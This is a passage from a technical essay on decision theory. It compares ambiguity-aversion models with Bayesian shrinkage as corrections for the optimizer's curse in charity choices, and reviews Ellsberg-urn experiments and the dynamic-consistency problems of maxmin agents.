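**Smooth model.** With the exponential φ, the average of φ(μ) over the normal distribution is −exp(−λV + λ²σ²/2)/λ. A sure value x would give −exp(−λx)/λ. The two are equal when

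x = V − λσ²/2.

**Multiplier preferences.** The worst distribution turns out to be the same bell curve shifted down by some amount δ. Its relative entropy is δ²/2σ², so the agent minimises V − δ + θδ²/2σ². The minimum is at δ = σ²/θ, which gives

V − σ²/2θ.

This is the smooth score with λ = 1/θ. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* notes the same link between relative entropy penalties and the smooth model in general.

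The next table applies these formulas to the four charity programmes from the earlier shrinkage example, with a standard error of 50 for grounded programmes and 200 for speculative ones.

| Programme | Estimate | Shrinkage | Maxmin, k = 2 | Smooth or multiplier, λ = 0.02 (θ = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 150 | 120 | 50 | 125 |
| Speculative | 400 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Grounded | −150 | −120 | −250 | −175 |
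| Speculative | −150 | −30 | −550 | −550 |

In the top pair, both penalties lead to the right choice, the grounded programme, but this depends on the size of the penalty. The maxmin choice switches at k = 5/3, where both programmes score about 67. An agent who uses a 90% confidence interval has a k of 1.645 and chooses the speculative programme, while one who uses a 95% interval chooses the grounded one. Maxmin theory gives no reason to prefer either interval. The smooth choice switches at λ = 1/75, and the multiplier choice at θ = 75.

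In the bottom pair, shrinkage ranks the speculative programme higher, but any positive penalty ranks the grounded one higher. This is because the two estimates are equal and the penalty lowers the speculative programme's estimate more.

### Why no fixed attitude reproduces shrinkage

To give the same score as shrinkage, the smooth penalty λσ²/2 would have to equal the amount that shrinkage deducts, which is (V − m)σ²/(τ² + σ²). Solving for λ gives a separate value for each option:

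λᵢ = 2(Vᵢ − m)/(τ² + σᵢ²).

The matching λ is 0.024 for the grounded programme, with an estimate of 150, and 0.016 for the speculative one, with an estimate of 400. It is zero when an option's estimate equals the prior mean and negative when the estimate is below the mean, so the agent would then have to like ambiguity. For the lower confidence bound rule, the matching k is σᵢ(Vᵢ − m)/(τ² + σᵢ²). This is 0.6 for the grounded programme and 1.6 for the speculative one, and it is also negative below the mean.

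In the smooth model, φ describes a taste that stays the same when the agent's information changes. But the matching λ depends on the estimate, its noise and the prior, all of which are information. The separation of taste from information, which Klibanoff and colleagues value, therefore prevents φ from replacing shrinkage.

An agent who only wants to choose well needs to rank the options correctly, which is easier than scoring them correctly, but no single k is enough even for that. A speculative programme has a weight of 0.2 and a grounded one 0.8, so the two are equally good when the speculative estimate is four times the grounded one. The lower confidence bound rule switches at that point only if k equals the grounded estimate divided by 50. The right k is 3 if the grounded estimate is 150, 1 if it is 50, and −3 if it is −150. So how much to penalise a poorly understood option depends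 on how good the well understood alternative looks.

A fixed λ comes close to shrinkage when all the estimates are precise compared with the true differences between options, and the leading options have similar estimates. For example, if two programmes have estimates of 200 and standard errors of 10 and 20, the matching λ is 0.040 for the first and 0.038 for the second, so a single value would suit both. But the correction matters least in such cases. Here, shrinkage takes only 2 lives off the first estimate and 8 off the second.

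A fixed penalty can also work well if the agent keeps facing the same kind of choice. With titotal's fifteen grounded and fifteen speculative programmes, the best fixed k is about 3, by a rough calculation. An evaluator using it would save at most two or three fewer lives per million dollars than one using the exact weights, who would save nearly 160. In that setting the case for a simple habit of caution is strong, provided the agent can find the right k.

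Fear of misspecification doesn't by itself shrink an estimate towards a prior mean either. Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, ask which estimator a researcher should use if the model of the data may be wrong. They measure losses by squared error. In their simplest case, which places no restrictions on how the model might fail, the best estimator in large samples is still maximum likelihood. For a single noisy measurement, this means reporting the measurement itself. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* has a similar example in which a forecaster who fears misspecification expects larger losses but makes the same forecast. These results concern estimating one quantity, not choosing among many options.

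### Penalising an estimate that is already corrected

The formula V − λσ²/2 applies to an agent who takes the estimate at face value. But in the smooth model, an agent with a prior evaluates the option using its posterior. The posterior mean is already the corrected estimate, so φ adds a second deduction.

The second deduction can reverse a correct choice. If the speculative programme has an estimate of 800 and the grounded one still has 150, shrinkage reduces these to 160 and 120, so the speculative programme is better by 40 lives per million dollars. The posterior variance is the noise variance multiplied by the shrinkage weight, which gives standard deviations of about 89 and 45. A maxmin agent with k = 2 who starts from the corrected values scores the speculative programme at −19 and the grounded one at 31, and so picks the worse programme. Any k above 0.9 has the same effect. The smooth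 penalty with λ = 0.02 also ranks them in the wrong order, at 80 and 100.

The penalty also makes the forecast too low. The grounded programme saves 120 lives on average, but its score is 31. An agent who treated that score as a forecast would underestimate the lives saved by 89 on average.

*How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (Buchak 2023) describes a case in which ambiguity lowers a programme's score even though its estimate isn't inflated. One programme raises the total good by 1 for certain. Another reduces the chance of a catastrophe worth −100 by about 0.01, so it also adds 1 on average, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 0.02. A donor who looks only at the worst case scores the second programme at zero and prefers the first. This preference can't be a correction for inflated estimates, because Buchak stipulates that the two programmes are equally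 good on average. She thinks the preference may still be reasonable, and leaves open which attitude donors should adopt.

### A worked case: uncertainty about the prior

The best case for ambiguity aversion applies it to the prior instead of the estimate. Suppose that the evaluator is confident that the average programme has no effect, but knows only that the standard deviation of true effects, τ, lies between 50 and 200. For each possible τ, the evaluator can calculate an ordinary posterior mean, and maxmin then takes the lowest:

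| Programme | Estimate | Posterior mean if τ = 50 | Posterior mean if τ = 200 | Maxmin score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 150 | 75 | 141 | 75 |
| Speculative | 400 | 23.5 | 200 | 23.5 |
| Grounded | −150 | −75 | −141 | −141 |
| Speculative | −150 | −9 | −75 | −75 |

In this worked derivation, the agent picks the grounded programme from the top pair and the speculative one from the bottom pair, as it would under shrinkage. When an estimate is high, the worst case is that programmes differ little, so the estimate is mostly luck. A low estimate is worst if programmes differ a lot, because then it is probably accurate. Because the agent reasons through the prior, it gives a noisy estimate less weight whether the estimate is high or low.

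*Objective and Subjective Rationality* proposes that preferring one option to another is objectively rational if the option is at least as good under every prior in the set. If the better option depends on the prior, maxmin can be a subjectively rational way to decide. In the bottom pair, the speculative programme is better for every τ between 50 and 200, but an agent who subtracts a penalty from the raw estimate picks the other programme. In the top pair, the speculative programme is better only if τ is above about 141, so the priors don't settle the choice, and maxmin selects the cautious option.

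Uncertainty about the prior mean works similarly. If τ is 100 but the mean could be anywhere from −50 to 50, the top pair scores 110 and 40, and the bottom pair −130 and −70. The worst case is a mean of −50 for every programme, so these scores are just shrinkage estimates with a pessimistic prior.

Caution can lead the maxmin agent to choose the worse programme when the true spread is larger than the worst case. Among programmes with above-average estimates, the agent chooses as if it were sure that τ is 50. A speculative programme then needs an estimate of 1,275 to match the grounded one with an estimate of 150, but if τ is actually 100, an estimate of 600 should be enough. If the speculative programme's estimate is 1,000, the agent turns it down and gives up 80 lives per million dollars.

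The agent also has to set limits on τ, and the lower limit largely determines the result. If the evaluator estimates τ² from thirty grounded programmes, as described earlier, going two standard errors either way gives a useful range for τ of about 58 to 129. For thirty speculative programmes, the range includes zero. If τ could be zero, every above-average estimate might be pure luck, so maxmin scores all of those programmes at exactly the prior mean and doesn't rank one above another. The method is therefore least helpful for a purely speculative field, where the evaluator has the most reason to doubt the prior.

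One partial answer is to examine the worst-case prior before relying on it, an idea that *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* credits to the statistician Jack Good. An evaluator who finds that the whole decision depends on a τ of 50 can ask whether programmes could really be that similar, which is a more specific question than how much ambiguity to tolerate. The calculation also assumes that the agent updates every prior in the set separately, which causes problems when choices are made in sequence.

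### Does the correction grow with the number of options?

The curse grows with the number of options, so an agent correcting for it should deduct more, on average, from the winning estimate when there are more options. Shrinkage does this because it deducts more from higher estimates, and the winning estimate tends to be higher when there are more options.

The ambiguity models score each option by itself, so adding other options doesn't change the score, which economists call menu independence. Shrinkage with a known prior has this property too. But the ambiguity penalties above also don't depend on the estimate, so an agent who applied them would mark down the winner by the same amount however many options there were. An evaluator who looks at one randomly chosen programme has no winner's curse to correct. Shrinkage then deducts nothing on average, but the lower confidence bound rule still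 deducts k standard errors.

The best fixed penalty therefore grows with the number of programmes, so an agent whose penalty suits small choices will trust speculative estimates far too much in large ones. Suppose the evaluator compares the best-looking grounded programme with the best-looking speculative one and wants the k that saves the most lives on average. With one programme of each kind, the best k is exactly 0, because low estimates are as common as high ones. With two of each kind it is about 1, with fifteen about 3, and with five hundred about 6. These figures are also worked derivations, and all but the first are approximate.

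If the prior is unknown, the estimates of the other options are also evidence about it. An agent with a hierarchical model may then change an option's score when new options appear, even though that option's estimate stays the same. An ambiguity-averse agent would do this only if it used the new estimates to revise the set of priors or its belief about them. Menu independence in an agent's choices is therefore compatible with shrinkage based on a known prior, but it is evidence against the agent learning the prior from the options.

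### A preference for mixtures

Another test is whether the agent likes to mix options. One of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms is that if an agent is indifferent between two options, it likes any mixture of them at least as much as either one. Schmeidler had already proposed this as a definition of uncertainty aversion. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on black and a bet on yellow are equally ambiguous, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives a one in three chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. A maxmin agent therefore prefers tossing the coin to betting directly on black or yellow.

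Shrinkage never makes an agent strictly prefer to split money between two programmes when value is linear, meaning that each dollar given to a programme does as much good as the last. Splitting the money then yields a weighted average of the two posterior means, which can't exceed the higher one. If the means are equal, the agent is indifferent to splitting, and otherwise the agent gives everything to the programme with the higher mean. This holds whether or not the estimates share errors.

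Under the smooth model, an agent can prefer to split money between programmes. If two grounded programmes have independent errors and estimates of 150, each scores 125 when λ = 0.02. Giving half the money to each leaves the average estimate at 150 but halves the variance, so the score rises to 137.5. The agent would split even if the second programme's estimate were 140, although the corrected value of the split would then be 4 lives lower than that of the first programme alone.

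Buchak works out when a maxmin donor would do the same. A donor has $200 for two charities, and each $100 given to a charity does either 1 or 2 units of good. Let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second charity, respectively, do 2 units per $100. On average, giving everything to the first charity does 2 + 2p units of good, giving everything to the second does 2 + 2q, and splitting the money equally does 2 + p + q. The average for splitting is halfway between the other two, so a donor with definite probabilities never strictly prefers to split.

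Now suppose that p and q could each be 0.25 or 0.75. If both could be 0.25 at once, the worst case is 2.5 for all three plans, and splitting gains nothing. But if one must be 0.75 whenever the other is 0.25, splitting is worth 3 for certain, and the donor strictly prefers it. Buchak suggests that charities may be related in this way when their success depends on opposing scientific models. A maxmin donor thus splits only when the unknown probabilities constrain each other. Similarly, splitting doesn't raise the lower confidence bound if the true values of two programmes can be at the bottom of their intervals at once.

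Gilboa and Marinacci show that for any maxmin agent whose set C contains more than one distribution, there are two options such that the agent is indifferent between them but strictly prefers a fifty-fifty mixture of them to either one. Those two options may not be among the ones actually on offer.

A donor who splits money between charities isn't necessarily ambiguity-averse. Buchak notes that splitting also makes sense if a charity can use only so much money, or if the donor dislikes risk. A test that rules out these reasons can still miss some ambiguity-averse agents. Epstein (1999), in *A Definition of Uncertainty Aversion*, objects to economists' wide use of Schmeidler's definition and gives a Choquet agent as a counterexample. The agent assigns capacities of 8/24 to red, 7/24 to each of the other two colours, 13/24 to those two together, and 12/24 to red with either of them. It makes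 both of the usual Ellsberg choices but values a coin toss between the two ambiguous bets at 0.27 of the prize, less than the 0.29 it assigns to either bet alone. If value is linear and an agent is indifferent to risk, a strict preference for mixing is evidence of something other than shrinkage. However, the lack of that preference doesn't show that the agent is merely correcting estimates.

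## Ambiguity aversion as a habit learned elsewhere: derivations and laboratory evidence

People may dislike ambiguity out of habit. A fixed penalty on poorly understood options can do nearly as well as shrinkage for someone who keeps facing the same kind of choice, and Compte and Postlewaite suggested that people could learn such a penalty from experience with noisy estimates. Other economists have derived much the same habit from different experiences, such as facing risks that come in bundles or opponents who know more or can change the odds. If the habit comes from one of these experiences, it would be the right size to correct the optimizer's curse only by luck, because it was not learned in response to estimation error.

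### Bets that come in bundles

Someone who buys a used car takes on the repair costs of the engine, the transmission and every other part. These costs tend to be high or low together because they all depend on the car's overall condition. Halevy and Feltkamp (2005), in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty Aversion*, argue that most real decisions under uncertainty resemble buying a used car, and that people bring habits learned from such decisions to Ellsberg's experiment.

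The example uses Ellsberg's two urns, each holding 100 balls that are red or black. The first has fifty of each, and the second has an unknown mixture. A correct bet on the colour of a ball pays $100. Alice is an ordinary expected utility maximiser who thinks every mixture in the second urn is equally likely, so a single bet on red has a 50% chance of winning with either urn, and she is indifferent between them. But suppose she treats the choice as if there will be two draws, with the first ball put back before the second draw, and she must bet on the same colour both times.

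If a proportion p of the balls are red, Alice wins both bets on red with probability p². The average of p² is the square of the average of p plus the variance of p, which is 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3. For the known urn, the variance is zero, so the chance of winning twice is 1/4. The last column of the table is an added calculation of the sure amount that Alice would find as good as each pair of bets if her utility were the square root of her winnings.

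| Two bets | $0 | $100 | $200 | Equivalent sure amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known urn, red twice | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | $73 |
| Unknown urn, red twice | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | $65 |
| Unknown urn, red then black | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 | $81 |

The bets in the first two rows both pay $100 on average, but the unknown urn makes the extremes more likely, so anyone averse to risk prefers the known one. With ten draws, the chance of losing every bet is 1 in 11 for the unknown urn and about 1 in 1,000 for the known urn. The same argument works for Ellsberg's three-colour urn, as Halevy and Feltkamp show in their 1999 working paper of the same title. Two bets on black have the same average payoff as two bets on red, but the black bets both win 4 times in 27 instead of 3, and both lose 13 times instead of 12.

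Alice's choices look like those of an agent in the smooth ambiguity model. With square-root utility, her expected utility from two bets on an urn with a proportion p of red balls is about 20p − 5.9p². This is concave in p, so uncertainty about p lowers its average, as it would if φ were concave. But the curvature here comes entirely from her attitude to money.

The habit is also fairly mild. If the known urns held only 42 red balls, two bets on them would have a 66.4% chance of paying at least $100 and a 17.6% chance of paying $200. For two bets on the unknown urns, the chances are 66.7% and 33.3%. Even the most risk-averse person would then choose the unknown urns, so the penalty is at most 8 percentage points per bet. Under other symmetric priors, the limit can be as high as 21 points. By contrast, a maxmin agent who considers every mixture possible would prefer a known urn with a single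 red ball to an unknown urn.

Alice doesn't need to be sure that the bets come in bundles. She is indifferent between single bets, so even a small chance of a bundle makes her prefer the known urn, although the penalty shrinks with that chance. The general theorem also requires that, whatever the urn contains, one of the two ambiguous bets is clearly better than the other. Halevy and Feltkamp construct an example in which this condition fails and a risk-averse person seeks ambiguity.

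Alice's aversion therefore comes from risk aversion, not from choosing an overestimated option. Her forecast for the unknown urn is right on average, and if she were risk-neutral, she would be indifferent between the urns. The optimizer's curse, by contrast, disappoints risk-neutral choosers as much as anyone else. The charity evaluator in the earlier examples, who only counts lives, would not learn from bundles to penalize ambiguity. Correlated errors between options reduce the optimizer's curse, whereas Alice's aversion comes from correlated risks within a single option.

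The last row of the table shows that a small change can reverse the result. If Alice may bet on red in one draw and on black in the other, a mixture that hurts one bet helps the other, so the unknown urn becomes the safer choice. Halevy and Feltkamp acknowledge this in a footnote. Their explanation therefore applies better to a car, which a buyer must take whole, than to a series of separate bets.

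### Opponents who know more or can change the odds

A bet often comes from someone who would profit if you lost. Kadane (1992), in *Healthy scepticism as an expected-utility explanation*, argues that Ellsberg's choices are no paradox if the chooser thinks the person offering the bets might act strategically. Suppose you see a 10% chance that this person will wait for your bet and then fill the three-colour urn to minimise your chance of winning. A bet on black then wins 30% of the time instead of 33%, and a bet on red or yellow wins 63% of the time instead of 67%. The bets with known odds are unaffected, so you should prefer both of them. A single set of probabilities for the colours can't explain these choices, because the urn's contents depend on which bet you make.

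An opponent who doesn't cheat can still be dangerous to bet against. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information* (Morris 1997), two people consider an even-odds bet on whether a Republican will win an election. One initially puts the chance at 75%, the other at 25%. Each privately sees a signal between 0 and 1, and high signals are more likely if the Republican will win. If the optimist considered only their own evidence, they would bet on any signal above 0.25. In equilibrium they bet only on signals above 0.5, even though a signal of 0.5 leaves their own estimate at 75%.

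They are this cautious because the bet takes place only if the pessimist also accepts, and the pessimist accepts only after a signal below 0.5. Such a signal is three times as likely if the Republican will lose, so the optimist's odds of three to one fall to evens once the pessimist accepts. In this example, nobody bets unless the optimist's initial odds are more than four times the pessimist's. Each person bets for the event at some prices and against it at others, but refuses to bet either way at prices in between. Economists often attribute this gap to ambiguity aversion.

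Morris's bettors face a kind of selection, and he notes that a "winner's curse" in betting is implicit in his model. But the opponent does the selecting, using information that the bettor lacks, so the bettor learns a great deal from the opponent's acceptance. An evaluator with a known prior learns nothing new when a programme comes top of the list, because the evaluator's own estimates determined the list. How cautious a bettor should be depends on what the opponent knows, and if there is no opponent, the bettor needs no caution, however noisy the bettor's own estimate is.

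The right response is also not always a simple deduction from the bettor's estimate. Morris finds a case in which each person's signal is either good or bad, and a bettor with a bad signal would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event occurs, would refuse to pay 60 cents, and would pay 50 cents. Opponents with good signals no longer accept the bet at 60 cents, so learning that someone still accepts lowers the bettor's estimate of the ticket's value by more than the 10 cents saved.

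Morris concedes that hidden information can't directly explain Ellsberg's choices. Someone who offers you only a bet on red may know that there are few red balls, but someone who lets you choose the colour reveals nothing about the mix. He suggests that people sensibly distrust anyone who asks them for odds at which they would bet either way, and that they follow this rule even in the rare cases where it doesn't apply.

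Al-Najjar and Weinstein make this misapplied habit their main explanation. They point out that ambiguity-averse people behave just like someone playing against an opponent who sets the odds. Maxmin, for example, ranks each bet as if an enemy saw the bet and then chose the distribution. Caution is sound when someone can manipulate the odds but a mistake when nobody can. Treating ambiguity aversion as just a taste removes this distinction. They cite the economist Richard Zeckhauser's view that investors are too careless when the other side knows more and too cautious when the other side is equally ignorant.

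Ozdenoren and Peck (2008), in *Ambiguity aversion, games against nature, and dynamic consistency*, make the imagined opponent explicit as a malevolent "nature" that can act at any ambiguous moment. Their games differ in when nature and the chooser move. As Al-Najjar and Weinstein summarise the results, the best way to respond to new information depends on the game. For instance, if the chooser thinks that nature may tamper with the urn more than once, it makes sense for them to anticipate their own changes of mind.

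Selection by an opponent and the optimizer's curse can occur together. A charity that reports only its most flattering study does some of the selecting before the evaluator sees any estimates, so the evaluator is right to be suspicious. But an evaluator who commissions thirty honest estimates and picks the highest still faces the full optimizer's curse, even with no opponent.

### An experiment on who fills the urn

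If suspicion drives the ambiguity aversion in Ellsberg's choices, people should show it less often when the urn is filled by someone who gains when they win. Dominiak and Duersch (2015) tested this in *Benevolent and Malevolent Ellsberg Games*, with 104 choosers in Heidelberg. Each faced an urn with 10 red balls and 20 that were black or yellow, made Ellsberg's two choices, and won €4 for each successful bet. In one version, another participant filled the urn and earned whatever the chooser earned. In a second, the other participant started with €12 and lost whatever the chooser won. In the third, the experimenters filled the urn without saying how.

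The share of people who took the known odds in both choices was 22.6% with a friendly filler, 48.5% with a hostile one and 57.5% in the standard version. The friendly version differed significantly from both of the others, but the hostile and standard versions did not differ significantly from each other. Dominiak and Duersch infer from this that people see the usual experiment as a game against the experimenter. With groups of 30 to 40 people, though, a real difference between the hostile and standard versions could easily go undetected.

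The friendly version also gave choosers a new reason to bet on a colour. A friendly filler gains by using only black or only yellow balls, and many fillers did so. On average, a chooser wins 1.33 of the two bets by guessing the colour correctly, 0.67 by guessing wrong, and 1 by taking the known odds. Some choosers may therefore have abandoned the known odds in the hope of matching the filler, even if they had never been suspicious. That strategy requires treating the two choices as a single problem. *Randomize at your own Risk* reports that only about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects in another experiment did this.

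The result is still hard to reconcile with a theory of fixed tastes, because all the choosers had the same information about the proportions. It is equally hard to reconcile with the idea that people are correcting their estimates, because changing who did the filling more than halved the preference for known odds without making an honest estimate any noisier.

### Ambiguity and compound lotteries

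Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, compared several explanations by adding two urns to Ellsberg's pair. Each urn held ten balls, red or black:

- Urn 1 had five of each.
- Urn 2 had an unknown mixture.
- Urn 3 had a number of red balls drawn at random from 0 to 10.
- Urn 4 was all red or all black, with equal probability.

Urns 3 and 4 are compound lotteries, in which one random draw determines the odds of the next. Multiplying the probabilities, which Halevy calls reducing the compound lottery, shows that a bet on either urn has exactly a 50% chance of winning, the same as a bet on urn 1.

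The 142 subjects chose a colour for each urn, which removed the worry about a better-informed seller. They then stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. A computer generated a random offer, and the subject sold if the offer exceeded the stated price. This procedure gives most people a reason to state their true value. A winning bet paid 2 Canadian dollars for 104 of the subjects and 20 dollars for the other 38.

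The theories predict different prices for an ambiguity-averse person:

| Theory | Predicted prices |
|---|---|
| Maxmin, in its standard form | Urns 1, 3 and 4 equal, urn 2 lower |
| Segal's theory, in which people distort probabilities at each stage | Urns 1 and 4 equal, urn 3 lower |
| Habits learned from bundled risks | Urn 1 highest, then urn 3, then urn 4 |

The bundling prediction follows from the same calculation. If Alice bets twice on the same colour, her probability of winning both times is 25% for urn 1, 35% for urn 3 and 50% for urn 4.

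Only 23 subjects gave urns 1, 3 and 4 the same price, and 22 of them also priced the unknown urn the same as urn 1. If reducing compound lotteries were unrelated to how people price the unknown urn, about five of the 23 would have done so. Of the 119 subjects who did not reduce the compound lotteries, 113 priced the unknown urn differently from urn 1. Among people who treated the urns differently, Halevy found two about equally common patterns, one matching Segal's theory and the other matching bundling. The smooth model also predicts the second pattern if people dislike uncertainty about the odds even when the odds come from a known lottery, so the pattern doesn't show that anyone learned the habit from bundles.

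Al-Najjar and Weinstein say that the 95% of non-reducers who failed the second test were ambiguity-averse. But Halevy's count includes everyone who priced the two urns differently, even people who preferred the unknown one. Both tests also required exactly equal prices, so a careless subject could fail both, which would exaggerate the link between the two failures. Halevy trained the subjects who played for higher stakes more thoroughly to reduce confusion.

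The link suggests that much of what looks like a dislike of unknown probabilities is a reaction to odds that come in stages. Urns 3 and 4 have no unknown probabilities and require no estimates, so a correction for estimation error should not change their prices. In two earlier experiments that Halevy describes, people on average ranked an urn like urn 3 between the known urn and the unknown one, which suggests that the reaction to staged odds explains only part of the apparent dislike.

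### Avoiding ambiguity when it offers better odds

A bet can be ambiguous and still be certain to have better odds than the alternative. For example, a bet might pay if two balls drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls match in color, with the first ball returned before the second draw. If p is the proportion of red balls, the bet wins with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least one half for any p. Its odds are therefore always better than those of a bet with a known 49% chance of winning.

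*A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (2023) reports an experiment on choices of this kind with a nationally representative US sample of 708 people. Of these, 55% preferred a bet with known odds to an ambiguous bet that always had a higher chance of winning. The design indicated that misunderstanding was not the main cause.

None of the mechanisms above can easily justify this choice. A hostile opponent who can only change the mixture can't push the odds below those of the known bet, and a bundle of ambiguous bets is still better than a bundle of known ones. Shrinking the estimate of p doesn't justify the choice either, since the ambiguous bet wins more often at every value of p. People who make this choice seem to be reacting to ambiguity itself, and the same reaction would lead them to reject a noisy option even if it were still the best after every plausible correction.

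### Pessimism or a pull towards the middle

Uniform pessimism lowers the value of every ambiguous gain. Shrinkage moves uncertain probabilities towards a middling default, so it lowers the value of likely gains but raises the value of unlikely ones. If the default is 50% and a person's own judgement gets a weight of 0.6, a 90% chance counts as 74% and a 10% chance as 26%. The same shift applies to losses, so ambiguity makes a likely loss look better and an unlikely one worse.

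Experiments have often found roughly this pattern, with people avoiding ambiguity when gains are likely and seeking it when gains are unlikely or losses are likely. Psychologists and economists use the term "ambiguity insensitivity" for the underlying failure to distinguish enough between probabilities. In *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty* (2011), Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues measured it by fitting a curve that relates each person's willingness to bet to their own probability judgements. A low curve means pessimism and a flat one means insensitivity, two things that a single measure of ambiguity aversion mixes together.

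*Cognitive Uncertainty* (Enke and Graeber, 2023) links insensitivity to people's doubts about their own decisions. Participants reported how sure they were that they had chosen what was best for them. The less sure they were, the less their answers varied with the stated probabilities and the closer those answers came to an intermediate value. Making the problems more complex had a similar effect. This could also help explain Halevy's result, since odds that come in stages are harder to work out.

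This is much closer in form to shrinkage than uniform pessimism is. The pull works in both directions and grows with the noise in a person's judgement. It even gives the right answer when two programmes have equally poor estimates and the noisier one is the better bet, a case that every fixed penalty gets wrong.

But the default matters as much as the strength of the pull towards it. Shrinkage moves an estimate towards the average of comparable options, while an intermediate default may have nothing to do with how often such projects succeed. Consider a project with a 5% chance of saving 2,000 lives and a safe alternative that saves 150. The project saves 100 lives on average, so the alternative is better. With a default of 50% and a weight of 0.6 on the estimate, the 5% chance counts as 23%, and the project appears to save 460 lives on average. An optimizer should be especially wary of long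 shots with large payoffs, but here the pull towards the middle makes them look better. If few comparable projects succeed, the default might instead be 2%, which would reduce the estimate to 76 lives.

Halevy's subjects priced each urn separately, and Dominiak and Duersch's subjects compared two bets at a time. Neither experiment varied the number of ambiguous options or gave people noisy estimates to choose from, so neither can show whether people become more cautious as the curse grows. To test this directly, researchers could show people noisy estimates of two, fifteen or thirty options and ask what they expect from their favourite.

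## Do ambiguity-averse agents stick to their plans?

Picking the best of many options usually takes more than one step. A charity evaluator, for example, commissions studies, waits for the results and then chooses a programme. For someone who maximises expected utility, the plan that was best at the start is still best at every later step. This isn't guaranteed for an agent who makes Ellsberg's choices, so the ambiguity aversion that protects it from overestimated options could also make it abandon good plans.

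### A clue that changes the agent's mind

Al-Najjar and Weinstein use a version of Ellsberg's urn with forty black balls and eighty that are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent is indifferent to risk, follows maxmin expected utility and thinks any mixture of red and yellow is possible.

Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent wins $10. If it isn't, the agent bets on black or on red, and a correct bet pays $10. Before the draw, planning to bet on red amounts to betting on red or yellow, which wins with probability exactly two thirds and is worth $6.67. Planning to bet on black amounts to betting on black or yellow. In the worst case there are no yellow balls, so this plan is worth $3.33. The agent therefore plans to bet on red.

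Then it learns that the ball is not yellow, and it applies Bayes' rule to each prior in its set separately. If all eighty unknown balls are red, the probability of black is now one third. If none of them are, the ball must be black. In the worst case, a bet on black is now worth $3.33 and a bet on red is worth nothing, so the agent switches to black.

The original plan looked good because an urn with few red balls has many yellow ones, so the two colors hedge each other. Once the clue rules out yellow, red is no longer hedged.

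The smooth ambiguity model can produce the same reversal. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) gives an example in which every mixture is equally likely, a winning bet pays $100 and φ(x) = ln(1 + x). Before the clue, the agent prefers the plan with known odds, which scores 4.21, to the ambiguous plan, which scores 4.17. After the clue, if the agent updates each distribution but leaves the weights on them unchanged, it prefers the ambiguous plan, which now scores 3.98 against 3.69 for the plan with known odds.

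### Why something has to give

Consequentialism is the principle of choosing at each step only by what can still happen, ignoring past choices and events that did not occur. Dynamic consistency is the principle of still wanting, at each later step, to carry out the plan that was best at the start.

Suppose two plans pay the same if the ball is yellow. Dynamic consistency requires the agent to rank them the same way before and after learning that the ball isn't yellow. Consequentialism requires that the later ranking not depend on what yellow would have paid, so the earlier ranking can't depend on it either. This is the sure-thing principle. Ellsberg's choices violate it, so an agent who makes them must give up either dynamic consistency or consequentialism.

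In *Two out of three ain't bad*, a 2009 reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, Siniscalchi describes this as a choice of two out of three: consequentialism, dynamic consistency, and the freedom to have any attitude to ambiguity. He adds that a theorist can instead have "a little bit of each".

An agent that doesn't foresee its own change of mind can lose money for certain. Suppose it holds a bet on black or yellow and can pay $3 to swap it for a bet on red or yellow. It accepts, because it values the new bet at $6.67 and the old one at $3.33. If it then learns that the ball isn't yellow, it will pay another $3 to swap red back to black. It now holds its original bet and is $6 poorer. If the ball is yellow, it is $3 poorer than if it had never traded. In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's version the second swap is free, so the agent loses only the first fee, whatever the colour. Siniscalchi agrees that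 such naive behaviour is not rational.

An agent that does foresee the change will turn down the clue even when it is free. It knows that hearing the clue would lead it to the plan it now values at $3.33, while betting without the clue lets it have the plan it now values at $6.67. It would therefore pay up to $3.33 to avoid hearing the clue.

### Rectangular sets of priors

The repair that economists use most often keeps both principles and restricts the set of priors. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, split each prior into two parts: the probability of each clue, and the probability of each outcome given the clue. A set is rectangular if combining the first part of any prior with the second part of any others always gives a prior that is also in the set. For any P and Q in the set, it must also contain the R defined by

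R(outcome) = P(clue) × Q(outcome given clue).

Epstein and Schneider prove that a maxmin agent satisfying some standard conditions is dynamically consistent exactly when its set of priors is rectangular and it updates each prior by Bayes' rule. With a rectangular set, the agent can find the worst case one step at a time, working backwards, and get the same answer as it would by considering the whole problem at once.

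The urn's set is not rectangular. If all eighty unknown balls are yellow, the probability of "not yellow" is one third. If all eighty are red, the probability of black given "not yellow" is also one third. Combining the two gives black a probability of one ninth, although the agent knows it is one third. In the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one, the probability of black ranges from one ninth to 1. The bet on red or yellow is then worth nothing, while the bet on black or yellow is still worth $3.33. From the start, the agent plans to bet on black, and it sticks to that plan, but it no longer makes Ellsberg's choice between these two bets. Epstein and Schneider find the same reversal in their own version of the urn and accept that dynamic consistency is problematic there.

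More generally, *Dynamically consistent preferences under imprecise probabilistic information* points out that an agent may have to use priors that the objective information rules out. Epstein and Schneider defend this by distinguishing the probability laws an agent thinks possible from the set that represents its choices, which must also reflect backward reasoning. The distinction is coherent, but the agent still acts as if it had forgotten how many black balls there are.

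The clue also affects whether a set is rectangular. If the agent will learn whether the ball is black, its original set is already rectangular. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should not exclude the clues that cause problems for it. Epstein and Schneider reply in effect that the problem does not arise in many applications. For instance, an investor may believe that a quantity will rise or fall by one unit in each period, with the probability of a rise between 45% and 55%. An agent that describes its uncertainty one step at a time like this always gets a rectangular set.

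### Updating that depends on the plan

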